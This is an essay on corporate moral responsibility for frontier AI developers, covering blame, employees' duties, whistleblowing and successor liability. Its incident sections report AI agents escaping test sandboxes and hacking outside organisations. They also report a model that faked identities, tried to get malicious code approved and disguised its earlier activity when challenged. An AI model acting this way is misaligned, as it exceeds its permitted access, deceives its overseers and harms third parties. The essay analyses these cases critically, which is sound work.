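When a company risks everyone's lives, we cannot wait for the harm before assigning blame, because nobody would be left to do so. Häggström compares the first atomic test to OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but added that more research was needed. No catastrophe followed in either case. Whether OpenAI deserved blame depends on how good its grounds for "probably" were, and the lack of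 a catastrophe is weak evidence about that.

### "We could not have known"

In July 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI called its case an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). If nothing like it had happened before, the company has some excuse for not expecting it.

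But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), one of OpenAI's teams had already noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, and in late June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Hindsight makes such signals look clearer than they were, but the staff only needed to stop a test in which agents were already doing things OpenAI had not allowed. That did not require predicting an unprecedented event. Failing to stop it looks like negligence. It would be recklessness if the people with the power to stop the tests understood the danger and let them run, but OpenAI's account does not establish that.

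Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that Anthropic found three incidents among more than 141,000 test runs. An outside partner's test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed. The rarity of the failure and the partner's part in it both lessen Anthropic's blame. But *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Mexico Business News) reports that the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began to look only on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found all three by the next day, so it could have had the facts much sooner.

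Anthropic also knew its models' weaknesses. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it named two that it said it had described in earlier publications: explaining away evidence that a test was real, and being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

Companies' general warnings also bear on this excuse. In October, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The same filing mentioned AI systems that might act harmfully "at scale without human intervention", according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Companies selling shares have to disclose risks, and their lawyers have good reason to list every one they can think of, so the filing's 93 pages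 of risks do not show that Anthropic thinks each one is likely. The warnings also came too late to show what Anthropic knew in July. But a company that has warned of a possible danger has less excuse for not testing for it, so Anthropic owes more checking from now on.

### "It was legal"

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. The investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

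The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape a test. The Commission's enforcement powers also began only on 2 August, after both companies had disclosed the incidents.

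Even if the Act does not apply, the organisations that the agents hacked have the same moral complaint. A research exemption limits what a regulator may do to a laboratory, but it doesn't give the laboratory permission to endanger people outside it.

Legality carries some moral weight where lawmakers understood a risk, compared it with the benefits and set a limit. A bus company that obeys the speed limit and the maintenance rules can say that society has accepted the remaining danger. An AI company can seldom say this, because it knows far more about its models than any parliament does. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its governance framework in May, it said that its internal practices "go beyond current legal requirements". A company that takes credit for exceeding the law can hardly argue that obeying the law is enough, even if its only motive was to reassure customers.

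### "Others would build it anyway"

This excuse claims that the public would be in just as much danger if Tarn held back, and that Tarn may therefore go ahead. The second claim does not follow from the first. A hired killer is still guilty if his client would otherwise have hired someone else. Suppose that five companies are each about to release a model with the same dangerous ability, and that one release is enough to put it in criminals' hands. Each company can truthfully say that holding back alone would change nothing. If that made a release permissible, all five could go ahead and none would have done wrong, although together they had created the entire danger.

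The claim about the outcome is also often false. Tarn's release may come months before anyone else's, or show rivals that a method works.

The best defence of a careful developer is that taking part makes the outcome better. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers", as Ortutay reports. The defence assumes that someone will soon build these models whatever careful people do. Researchers can study the faults of the most capable models only if they have access to them. A leading company can also show that a safeguard works at a bearable cost, which makes it easier for governments to require it of everyone. And it can share what it learns, as OpenAI did when its disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. If the assumption is right, a developer that could do all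 this but stayed out would avoid involvement in a dangerous project but leave the public less safe.

Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them, and if he refuses, a more zealous man will get it. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse, because people are entitled to live by their deepest commitments. This reason to refuse is weaker for a company, at least if List is right that companies do not matter in themselves. The defence that someone worse would otherwise do the work may therefore be stronger for Anthropic than for George.

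However, the defence covers only what the developer does more carefully than its rivals, and the developer has to remain more careful as it grows. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve AI. OpenAI has quoted its own chief scientist's call for "extreme caution" about this kind of self-improvement. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic plans to do some of the most dangerous work in the field for the same reason as everyone else. It may do that work more safely, but it would need to show this.

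### "Competition left us no choice"

A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint has an excuse because nobody could expect her to refuse. A company might claim a similar excuse when competition threatens it with lost customers and, at worst, bankruptcy. If a company has no right to life of its own, its closure matters because of the jobs and savings that people would lose. Those losses are serious, but they can't excuse putting many lives at risk. They may still reduce the blame, since it is harder to act well when rivals profit from acting badly.

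Both companies also showed in 2026 that they had some choice. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of this kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic paused some tests and some training, and had earlier moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its spending commitments on computing at roughly $800 billion. Those commitments would make a long pause very expensive, but Anthropic chose to take them on.

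Anthropic distinguishes slowing down within one company from slowing down across the industry, which it says requires coordination with governments. No company deserves blame for failing to slow the whole industry by itself, but each can refuse to release a model it cannot make safe. A company might argue that a long pause would let reckless rivals take the lead, but this is the careful developer's defence again and needs the same evidence.

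### Owning a harm by failing to reform

On 28 November 1979 an Air New Zealand airliner on a sightseeing flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board (SKYbrary). A Royal Commission cleared the pilots (Lawlink 2020). Although nobody had intended the crash, the commission mainly blamed the airline, whose staff had changed the route in the flight computer without telling the crew.

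French used the case in *The Principle of Responsive Adjustment in Corporate Moral Responsibility* (1984) to explain how a company can become accountable for harm it did not intend. Under his *principle of responsive adjustment*, an agent is accountable for unintended harmful conduct if it does not afterwards change its ways to prevent a repetition.

French gives a smaller example in *A Principle of Responsive Adjustment* (1984). Sharp's Australian company advertised that a standards body had approved its microwave ovens, but the body had no standard for microwaves. The technical staff would have known this, but company procedure did not require anyone to ask them. After Sharp was prosecuted, it had technical staff check every advertisement. French holds that this reform was enough to clear Sharp of moral responsibility. If Sharp had changed nothing, there would have been clear grounds for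 agreeing with the judge who called the advertisement a "gross and wicked attempt to swindle the public".

Critics object that French's principle works retroactively, since nothing Sharp did later could change whether it meant to deceive its customers on the day the advertisement appeared. *Group Responsibility and Historicism* describes two standard views of responsibility. On one, responsibility depends only on the agent's psychology when it acts. On the other, it also depends on the agent's earlier history. Later events make no difference on either view. French's principle also seems to excuse a company for its first disaster, however careless it was, as long as it reforms.

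French's defenders can avoid the retroactivity by treating the failure to reform as a new wrong. After the crash, the airline knew that its procedures could kill people, so keeping them would have been reckless even if the original error was innocent. A failure to reform can also be evidence about the past, since a company that does not care about the deaths now probably did not care much about safety before. These two points keep most of the principle's appeal but give up French's claim that reform clears a company, which seems mistaken. OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their controls after the summer's incidents, and Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", as Mexico Business News reports. This counts in their favour, but it does not show that they had taken enough care beforehand.

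### What blame and punishment achieve

When people blame a company, they judge it and also invite it to respond, but the response can be grudging. Morrison and colleagues quote a communications specialist who called United Airlines' apology to David Dao "through-gritted-teeth", and such an apology gives the victim little recognition. When Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge, the families could reasonably ask whether OpenAI was admitting a wrong or only expressing sorrow. Compensation can repair some of the damage without either, but a company that pays and admits nothing treats the harm as a business cost.

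Fines are also supposed to deter, but a percentage cap can make them too small. Suppose that Tarn has yearly sales of $20 billion, so that a 3% fine comes to $600 million. If a necessary safety test would cost it $100 million in delays, and one breach in ten leads to the full fine, the expected fine is

0.1 × $600 million = $60 million,

and it is cheaper to skip the test. A regulator could raise the fine, catch more breaches, or order Tarn to change its procedures and send someone to check that it has.

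Punishment can also discourage honesty. Aviation safety officials promote a *just culture*, which punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes that staff report, because staff who fear punishment hide their mistakes. The same reasoning applies to companies. If OpenAI had been punished severely for its disclosure, Anthropic might have been less willing to make one. Regulators should therefore punish concealment more severely than an error that a company promptly reports.

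Fines also face Velasquez's objection that they hurt innocent people. A fine on the *Herald*'s owners would have fallen partly on stewards and small shareholders who had no say in how the ship sailed. One answer is that punishment often hurts people who aren't being punished, such as the children of a jailed father. That is true, but who gets hurt still matters. Shareholders have a weaker complaint than a cook in the company canteen, because shareholders would have kept the profits from a skipped safeguard, and Anthropic's investors could read about the dangers before they bought.

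As a partial solution, the law professor John Coffee proposed in 1981 making companies pay in new shares instead of cash. If Tarn has a billion shares and gives 50 million new ones to a fund for victims, each existing shareholder's stake falls by just under 5%, and Tarn keeps its cash for wages and safety.

### Blaming a company into responsibility

Pettit gives another reason for holding groups responsible. Parents hold a child responsible a little before she is fit for it, and this helps her become fit. He thinks people can do the same with nations that are only beginning to act as agents. It could also work for companies. Suppose Tarn has no way of passing outsiders' complaints to its release committee. If people treat its silence as an insult rather than an inability to respond, Tarn may appoint someone to answer them and later give her a say in releases. Tarn would then be able to take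 complaints into account when deciding on releases, which it couldn't do before.

Morrison and colleagues describe a difficulty for this idea. John thinks resenting Jane would be useful, but her severe cognitive impairment exempts her from blame. Usefulness is the wrong kind of reason to resent someone, so John can only act as if he resented her. Likewise, the good effects of blaming Tarn do not show that Tarn deserves it. Pettit can accept this, because what parents say to a child can work before it is true. But Tarn would then deserve blame only for what it does after it acquires the ability. Blaming it for anything earlier would be retroactive in the way French's critics complain of.

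A frontier AI company could do a great deal of damage while it is learning, whereas a child usually does little. This is a reason to prefer List's proposal that such companies prove their fitness before they receive a licence.

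## What members owe when their company has a duty

A company can't apologise, withdraw a model or install a safeguard unless people there do it. If Tarn had a duty to the public not to release a model that helps amateurs make a virus, we still need to know what that duty required of the people who worked there, and which of them share the blame for the release.

### Three views of members' duties

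On the *sum view*, a company's duty is only shorthand for the duties of its members. If everyone at Tarn does what they owe the public, Tarn owes nothing more. Each member has the ordinary duty not to endanger others, adjusted to what that person knows and can do. This view suits individualists such as Velasquez.

Pettit holds the *separate view*, on which Tarn has a duty of its own in addition to its members' duties. Blaming either Tarn or its chief executive does not excuse the other, because each controlled something different. List adds in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that members are responsible for a company's act only if they carried it out knowingly and freely, authorised it, or designed the organisation that did it. A cleaner may help keep Tarn running without doing any of these things.

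Collins defends the *role view*, on which Tarn's duty also gives each member a duty to use their role so that Tarn does what it owes. Each member's duty depends on their role. In an example from Gendreau, a weak swimmer in a rescue team might have the job of phoning for help. A member who has done nothing wrong may therefore still have a duty to act.

Collins, in *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?*, extends this to the time after a wrong. She starts from the idea that a member's act is also the organisation's if the member does it *within* their role, meaning that the organisation sanctions it, and *because of* that role. A lecturer who goes on strike over her workload acts because of her role but not within it. If a member could use her role to disavow what her organisation did but stays silent, the organisation has, in that one respect, failed to disavow its own wrong. Collins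 counts this as a new wrong, committed by the member and, through her, by the organisation.

So a member who could have disavowed the wrong is to blame if she did not. Disavowal does not clear anyone who took part in the original wrong. A member whose role gives her no way to disavow the wrong has no duty to do so, but she may still be at fault if she chose to join or stay knowing that the organisation would probably do wrong.

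### Garrett's attack on leftover responsibility

French and Werhane made a bolder claim than Pettit's, that some of a company's responsibility cannot be redistributed to its people even in principle. In *Unredistributable Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Garrett accepts that companies are moral agents in a secondary sense, but he rejects French and Werhane's claim and revisits the cases they used to support it.

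Werhane's case was the telephone company AT&T, which kept women and minorities out of better jobs before 1973. For example, it advertised its low-paid operator jobs only under "Help Wanted – Women". It later paid $15 million to 15,000 people without admitting discrimination. Werhane thought that such a policy could develop as it passed from committee to committee, with each step blameless. Garrett replies that the later managers chose not to challenge the policy they had inherited, although the civil rights movement had been giving them reasons to do so since the 1950s.

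French's example was a DC-10 airliner that crashed near Paris in March 1974 because of a defective door. Three inspectors' stamps falsely certified that workers had modified the door. French blamed the manufacturer's lax inspection procedures and said that the individuals' responsibility did not "add up to" responsibility for the crash. Garrett points out that people set up those procedures and passed them on. Managers had also agreed to have the planes flying within twelve weeks, although an airline normally took about two years to introduce such a jet. Two of the inspectors denied using their stamps. Garrett argues that either they were lying or their superiors approved the plane without checking.

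Garrett also argues that if Gulf's rules let us redescribe three executives' votes as Gulf's decision, as French claims, we should be able to translate the decision back into votes. A company then cannot know or do anything that its members "taken collectively" could not. But this argument has the same problem as pooling employees' knowledge in court, since Tarn's twenty project teams collectively had the figures for a total risk that none of them knew about.

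Garrett seems right about the two cases, though he does not show that the same holds in every case. The separate view does not depend on the claim he attacks. Tarn can be to blame for how it makes decisions, and its chief executive for how he voted, without anyone calculating a shortfall.

### Taking part in a bad culture

Garrett uses Aristotle's term *akrasia*, acting against one's own better judgment, to explain how decent people produce terrible results together. He thinks the temptation in companies is usually status, and that colleagues share it and give one another reasons not to worry. They behave well at home, and tell themselves they will cut corners only in a crisis, or only where competitors would too. These limits make the fault harder to notice, which helps it last.

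In *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, Collins treats culture as part of a company's decision procedure. A committee's rules may give everyone an equal say while custom lets the older men speak first and longest. On this view, people who keep a custom going help run the procedure. If a Tarn engineer rolls his eyes whenever the safety team speaks, he makes the next warning a little less likely to be heard. He should answer for that, though not for the virus, and the fact that his colleagues do the same doesn't excuse him.

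Not everyone in a bad culture is akratic, because akrasia requires some suspicion that one is doing wrong. An employee who sincerely believes that a quick launch will keep a more reckless rival out of the market may be mistaken, perhaps negligently, but he isn't weak-willed. Garrett would ask whether he had to talk himself into that belief.

### Five people at Tarn

Suppose Tarn's testers report that its new model helps amateurs make a virus. The chief executive reads the report and votes for release. The safety lead votes against it and is outvoted. A director votes to ratify the decision without reading the report. An engineer who trained the model had noticed the same danger and told nobody. An accountant who pays Tarn's computing bills knows only that a launch is near. After the release, someone uses the model to make the virus, and people die. All five are members on Collins's account,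 which counts a bank's directors, employees and shareholders as members but not the independent brokers who sell its products.

On all three views, before the release, the chief executive must vote no, the director must read the report and refuse to ratify, and the engineer must tell the testers what he has seen. On the role view, the engineer must do more, such as offering to work on a safeguard.

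The views differ on what the safety lead owes. On the sum view, she has done her part once she has honestly warned the committee and voted no, unless a further step would probably help. On the separate view, she owes no more than that, but Tarn itself has still failed. On the role view, her duty continues as long as her post gives her another way to act, so she should take the report to the board before it votes. According to the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, safety staff at OpenAI urged managers to notify the authorities. If they did, they were using their roles in this way.

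The accountant owes nothing in particular under the sum and separate views. Under the role view, she should ask questions if she learns through her work, for example, that Tarn has moved money from safety tests to marketing.

The table shows whom each view blames after the release.

| | Sum view | Separate view | Role view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | To blame for ratifying a report she had not read | To blame for authorising the release | To blame for authorising it, and again if she does not disavow it |
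| Chief executive | Most to blame | Most to blame of the five | Most to blame, even if he disavows it now |
| Safety lead | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame if she also tried the board |
| Engineer | To blame for keeping quiet | To blame for knowingly helping | To blame for both, and again if he stays silent |
| Accountant | Not to blame | Not to blame | To blame only if her role lets her object and she does not |
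| Tarn | Nothing beyond its members' blame | To blame in its own right | To blame in its own right, and again where members stay silent |

Collins excuses the accountant if her job consists of matching invoices to orders, because nothing she does in it could disavow the release. But if Tarn holds a monthly meeting at which any employee may question the chief executive, she has a chance to disavow it there. The safety lead's recorded vote already counts as a disavowal, since Collins says it makes no difference whether a member acts before or after the wrong. But if Tarn keeps the model on sale after the deaths, it does a further wrong, which her earlier vote does not disavow.

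The role view includes the separate view's claim that Tarn has a duty of its own, and adds an account of what members must do about it. This makes it the most useful of the three views before a release, when somebody still has to act on that duty.

### Costly and useless objections

An employee who disavows a release may lose her job. Collins sets no exact limit on what members must bear, but holds that they must bear more when the wrong is graver. Someone who belongs to many wrongdoing organisations does not have to disavow everything those organisations do. Members should not stay silent, though, when the wrong is easy to discover and they would lose little by disavowing it. Speaking up at Tarn's staff meeting falls well within the limit when many lives are at stake. Giving up a career may exceed it, though an engineer whom rivals would quickly hire risks less than an accountant whose work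 visa depends on Tarn.

Disavowal may also be useless, because the virus has already escaped and the board will not listen. Collins replies that the point of disavowing is not to prevent or repair the wrong. She compares an organisation to Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to betray Jim, an escaped slave, but tears up the letter that would give him away. Huck's false belief remains a flaw in him even though he does not act on it. In the same way, a member's objection remains a good feature of a company that overruled it.

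That is true, but it would mean little to the families of the dead. A better reply is that people often underestimate what their objections achieve. Garrett suspects that some AT&T managers saw the injustice and kept quiet for fear of losing their colleagues' respect. If so, one objection might have shown the others that they were not alone. A dated memo also prevents executives from saying later that nobody warned them. If an objection would achieve nothing, the duty to make it seems weak, and a modest burden on the objector should excuse silence.

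One could also object that disavowal is too easy. The political philosopher Anna Stilz argues that even dissenting citizens must help repair the harm their state does, because they rely on the laws it provides. One might go further and say that an engineer who shares Tarn's mission cannot disclaim responsibility for how Tarn pursues it. Collins answers that people can support a goal and reject a particular way of pursuing it. This answer works for an engineer who sincerely objects, but not for one who writes a critical memo and then accepts his launch bonus.

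### Who pays

In *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, Collins argues that members should bear the costs of a company's wrong in proportion to how implicated they are in it. She distinguishes *enactors*, *endorsers* and *omitters*. The chief executive enacted the release, the director endorsed it, and the engineer, who had built the model, omitted to warn anyone. Suppose Tarn takes $900,000 of the victims' compensation from these three members' pay, and fair judges would set their degrees of implication at 5, 3 and 1. The chief executive would pay $500,000, the director $300,000 and the engineer $100,000. Coffee's proposal to fine companies in new shares would instead cost every shareholder the same proportion of their holding's value, whatever they had done.

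On Collins's account, members who are not implicated in the wrong may still owe something if they benefited from it or are well placed to repair the damage. If the launch added $20,000 to the value of the accountant's shares, she could fairly be asked to give up that gain. Garrett adds that those who remain may have to cover the debts of guilty colleagues who have left, since they took that risk when they joined. This argument is more convincing for people who joined a company that publicly warns of catastrophe than for people who joined a low-risk business such as a bakery.

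*Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez 2026) defines a *proxy* as someone whom another agent, the *principal*, has authorised to act for it, as a house owner authorises an estate agent to sell. Garcia-Godinez treats boards and chief executives as proxies, but not ordinary employees, who provide services under a contract. Unless one of them has an excuse, a company and its proxy share the blame for what they brought about together. If the proxy stayed within its authority, the company must compensate the victims. If the proxy exceeded that authority, the proxy must compensate them, though the company may also be liable for poor supervision. On this view, Tarn must compensate the victims of a release that its committee approved, but a chief executive who orders a launch by telephone without authority must compensate the victims himself.

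The account seems to conflict with Garcia-Godinez's view that a principal can authorise only what it is entitled to do itself, so that nobody can authorise a murder. If Tarn was not entitled to endanger the public, it apparently could not authorise the release, and the chief executive would have to pay after all. Danley raised a similar objection to French, that charters do not authorise crimes. The best solution is to say that Tarn authorised its chief executive to decide on releases in general, and that he used this authority badly. Garcia-Godinez seems to need this reading, because one of his examples of a wrong done through authorised agents is the blood-testing company Theranos misinforming its investors.

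### Staying, speaking out and resigning

Employees of AI companies have tried all three. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI much smarter than people, stayed for some time while he disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the month before, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After a public outcry, OpenAI released former staff from such agreements and said it would not take back their shares.

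In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked AI companies to let staff criticise them over risks and to set up ways to raise concerns anonymously. Four signatories still worked at OpenAI and withheld their names, while Neel Nanda signed openly as an employee of Google DeepMind. *Advanced artificial intelligence at a corporate responsibility crossroads* (Hemphill, 2025) presents employees as advocates for managing risk and describes their concern that AI companies have too much financial incentive to avoid effective oversight.

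Collins's test ranks objecting through the company's own channels above resigning or going to a newspaper, because only the internal objection clearly passes. An employee who resigns gives up the role she could have used to make the company disavow anything. One who goes to a newspaper usually acts without the company's sanction, so, like the striking lecturer, she acts because of her role but not within it. This ranking can't be right when the danger is grave and managers have already ignored the warning, because the people at risk need to know.

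The solution is to treat disavowal as one duty among several. Someone who knows of a serious danger also has an ordinary duty to warn those it threatens, which does not depend on her job. If a company's rules forbid all criticism, as in agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused, then on Collins's account its staff may no longer have a duty to disavow, but they still have a duty to warn. By forbidding criticism, the company also breaches its own duty to make sure warnings reach the people who make decisions.

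Staying is best while a member's objections can still change decisions. Tarn's safety lead has a vote and access to the board, and her replacement might be more compliant. If the board ignores her, she should report the danger to a regulator, or to the public if no regulator will act. She should resign if staying would mean carrying out the wrong herself, and she should say why, because a silent resignation removes an objector without informing outsiders. But people can talk themselves into staying, as Garrett's managers did. She could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave, such as a second release over her objection.

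### When AI agents do the work

All of this assumes that people do the company's work. The Institute for Ethics in AI's Oxford workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) addressed whether AI systems could be members of group agents, and how this would affect a group's obligations.

If membership only means occupying a role, an AI agent that reviews Tarn's test results is already a member, because Tarn has assigned it a job and staff rely on its conclusions. But on Collins's account, members can also owe a duty to use their role well, which requires some grasp of moral reasons. On Pettit's account, members must knowingly go along with what the group requires, and Garcia-Godinez's proxies must accept their role. It is doubtful that today's AI agents do any of these things in the relevant sense. List thinks that AI systems could become moral agents if engineers designed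 them to be. Until then, it seems best to treat an AI agent as part of Tarn's decision procedure. What it does in its assigned job is then Tarn's act, and Tarn cannot pass the blame on to it.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a pre-release security test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created fake identities, tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie says that nobody has attributed the unauthorised acts in OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents to a particular agent, whether the company or its developers. Fourie suggests that the law might one day recognise some AI systems as agents with duties and liabilities, in addition to their makers' responsibility and not as a substitute for it. That condition is essential, because without it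 a company could shift liability to an AI agent that has no money to pay damages.

Using AI agents leaves individuals with fewer decisions to answer for, but those decisions matter more. A manager who assigns a thousand agents to safety testing makes one choice where a thousand testers would each have made their own. List says that humans answer for an AI system's acts if they operated it, authorised its use or designed it. He worries that the system might do harm even if all of them were careful. But when Tarn builds, owns and runs its own agents, it fills all these roles, so it has more to answer for than before. It cannot use the agents' unpredictability as an excuse, because their unpredictability was a reason not to give them dangerous work.

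Replacing people also removes potential objectors. Suppose that 200 employees see a worrying test result and that each has an independent 1% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one of them objects is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If AI agents take over most of the work and only ten people see the result, the chance that someone objects falls to about 10%. The agents could be trained to object as well, but 190 copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so they may all object or all stay silent. Tarn could use several different models and appoint someone who is not responsible for the launch to read their objections, with the power to stop the launch.

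List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the AI can function as a moral agent or someone has agreed beforehand to take on the liability. At Tarn, the company should accept the liability, because an employee who accepted it for a thousand AI agents couldn't supervise them all or pay for the harm they caused.

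## Whether responsibility survives restructuring, mergers and new leadership

The company that ran the *Herald* had changed its name by the time of its trial, but it was still the company that had sent the ship to sea with its doors open. But companies also replace their boards, change their legal form, merge and split, and at some point it becomes doubtful whether the company that did the wrong still exists.

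A restructuring, merger or change of leadership could affect the *duty* not to endanger the public, the *blame* for a past breach, or the *debt of repair*, meaning what the company owes to the people it harmed. These can fall to different companies. Suppose Tarn's model has helped someone kill forty people, and Tarn then sells the model to another company. Because the buyer now runs the model, it has its own duty not to endanger anyone with it. Tarn is still to blame for the deaths, and it can compensate the families with the money from the sale. If it pays that money out to its shareholders and closes, the families have nobody to collect from unless the debt passes to someone else.

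### Four tests on one company

Suppose Tarn goes through four changes after the deaths. First, its chief executive, its board and most of its staff leave within a year, and their successors work under the same rules. Next, Tarn becomes a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose, and its new charter replaces the release committee with a committee of the board. It then merges into Corrie, a cloud-computing company ten times its size, which runs everything under its own rules. Finally, Corrie splits. It keeps the cloud business and the researchers, and a new company, Wick, takes the AI models and their customers. Both companies use Corrie's rules.

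We could count a company as the same one if it is the same legal entity, has the same decision structure, consists of the same people, or carries on the same activity with the same assets. The table applies each test to the company just before and just after each change.

| Change | Legal entity | Decision structure | People | Activity and assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New leaders and staff | Same | Same | Different | Same |
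| New legal form | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| Merger into Corrie | Different | Different | Mostly different | Same, as a division of Corrie |
| Split | Corrie is the same, Wick is new | Both are the same | Corrie is the same, Wick is new | Each carries on part |

The tests disagree about every change. The weakest is the test of people, under which a company remains the same if most of its staff stay. If a random fifth of Tarn's staff leave each year, most stay from one year to the next, but only about 11% (0.8¹⁰) of the original staff remain after ten years. The test would then imply that Tarn remained the same company from each year to the next but became a different one over the decade.

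The legal entity is the easiest to check, but lawyers can quickly create a new one and move the whole business into it. Activity and assets show who controls the danger now, but not who was at fault. For example, if Corrie had bought Tarn's models at a bankruptcy auction, it would be absurd to blame Corrie for the forty deaths.

The decision structure is the best guide to blame because, on French's theory and on List and Pettit's, it is what makes a company an agent. But if any change to that structure created a new company, Tarn could become one by rewriting a single rule. A better test allows the structure to change by its own procedures, as a person can change their mind and remain the same person. Tarn's board adopted the new charter under the old rules, so Tarn survives its change of legal form. It does not survive the merger, even though its board voted for that too, because afterwards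 no procedure settles what Tarn will do. If Corrie had kept the old committee running as a division with its old habits, Tarn would arguably have survived within Corrie.

The split raises a puzzle that philosophers have studied by imagining people who divide in two. If the old Corrie is identical to both companies, they must be identical to each other. But they can't be, because Wick could go bankrupt while Corrie prospers. Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that what matters is continuity rather than identity, and that continuity can branch and comes in degrees. If he is right, both companies can be responsible for what Corrie did before the split.

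We don't have to choose among the four tests, because each can settle a different question. The duty not to endanger falls on whoever runs the dangerous activity. Blame stays with the agent that did wrong for as long as its decision structure continues. The duty to repair the harm should pass to whoever receives the wrongdoer's assets. After the split, Wick therefore has the duty to keep Tarn's old models safe, and Corrie and Wick should both contribute to the families' compensation, because each took part of what Tarn owned. People can still say that Tarn did wrong, as they can of someone who has died, but the only remaining agents to blame for the release are the individuals who took part in it.

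### What passes to a buyer or a merged company

Under American law, liability mostly follows the legal entity. In *Successor Identity*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis explains that when two companies merge under a statute such as Delaware's, the surviving company owes everything both owed, as if it had incurred the debts itself. Corrie would therefore owe Tarn's victims whatever Tarn owed them.

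A company that buys another's assets usually takes on none of its liabilities. Courts recognise four standard exceptions:

- *Assumption*: the buyer agreed, in words or by its conduct, to take the liabilities on.
- *De facto merger*: the sale was a merger in all but name. Signs of this are that the seller's owners become owners of the buyer, the seller closes down, and the managers, staff and premises carry on.
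- *Mere continuation*: the buyer is really the seller wearing what one court called a "new hat".
- *Fraud*: the parties arranged the sale to escape the seller's debts.

States apply these exceptions differently. Delaware's courts mostly reject the de facto merger exception. California's supreme court added an exception in 1977, in a case about a man who fell from a defective ladder whose maker had sold its business. The court held that a company that buys a product line and continues making it can be liable for defective products the seller made. This could matter a great deal for AI companies, many of which are in California, if courts decide that a model is a product.

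American courts once treated the dissolution of a company like the death of a person, which ended any prosecution. In 1959 the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of dissolved companies where state law kept them in existence for that purpose, and in 1989 an appeal court held that a bank could not escape punishment by merging. Diamantis concludes that criminal liability now passes to every successor, and that after a split prosecutors could probably charge either company. France's highest court long refused to convict one company for the crimes of another it had absorbed, but it reversed that position in 2020. *French Supreme Court Reverses on Successor Liability*, in Today's General Counsel, advises buyers to look harder for hidden offences before they sign a deal.

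Companies that buy other companies have good reason to fear criminal liability more than debts. Jennings points out in *The Market for Corporate Criminals* that a buyer can make the seller promise to cover a debt but cannot pass on a punishment. Prosecutors can reduce this risk in practice. Financier Worldwide's *Inheriting the wind* reports that when the oil-services company Halliburton asked about a planned purchase, the US Department of Justice replied that buying the company would not by itself make Halliburton liable for that company's earlier bribery, provided that Halliburton found any misconduct promptly and reported it.

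### Diamantis's proposal

Diamantis thinks automatic liability punishes the wrong companies. Suppose an employee of a small firm commits a crime that nobody else there knows about. A large firm with excellent controls then buys the small one and applies those controls to it. Punishing the large firm would reform nothing, and it could not have prevented the crime.

Diamantis proposes that a successor should be open to punishment only if it shares the earlier company's *criminal identity*, meaning whatever feature of the organisation caused or allowed the crime. A jury would first identify that feature, such as a reckless culture or a missing check, and then decide whether the successor inherited it. In his example, staff at a bank called Fells Wargo open false accounts under pressure to meet sales targets. The bank then forces out its chief executive, adopts a new slogan and sells its wealth-management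 division, which had no such pressure. Diamantis would still punish the bank, because the pressure to sell remains, but not the buyer of the division.

Diamantis intends his proposal to reward honesty. At present, a company that investigates its own past makes it more likely that prosecutors will learn of a crime, and it remains liable however thoroughly it reforms. Under his rule, a company that found and removed the cause of the crime would no longer be liable to punishment, though it would still have to compensate the victims. He suggests that the same could apply to a company that reforms without merging or splitting. He also considers partial liability. If three defects led to a crime and the successor has repaired two, a $600 million fine might fall to $200 million.

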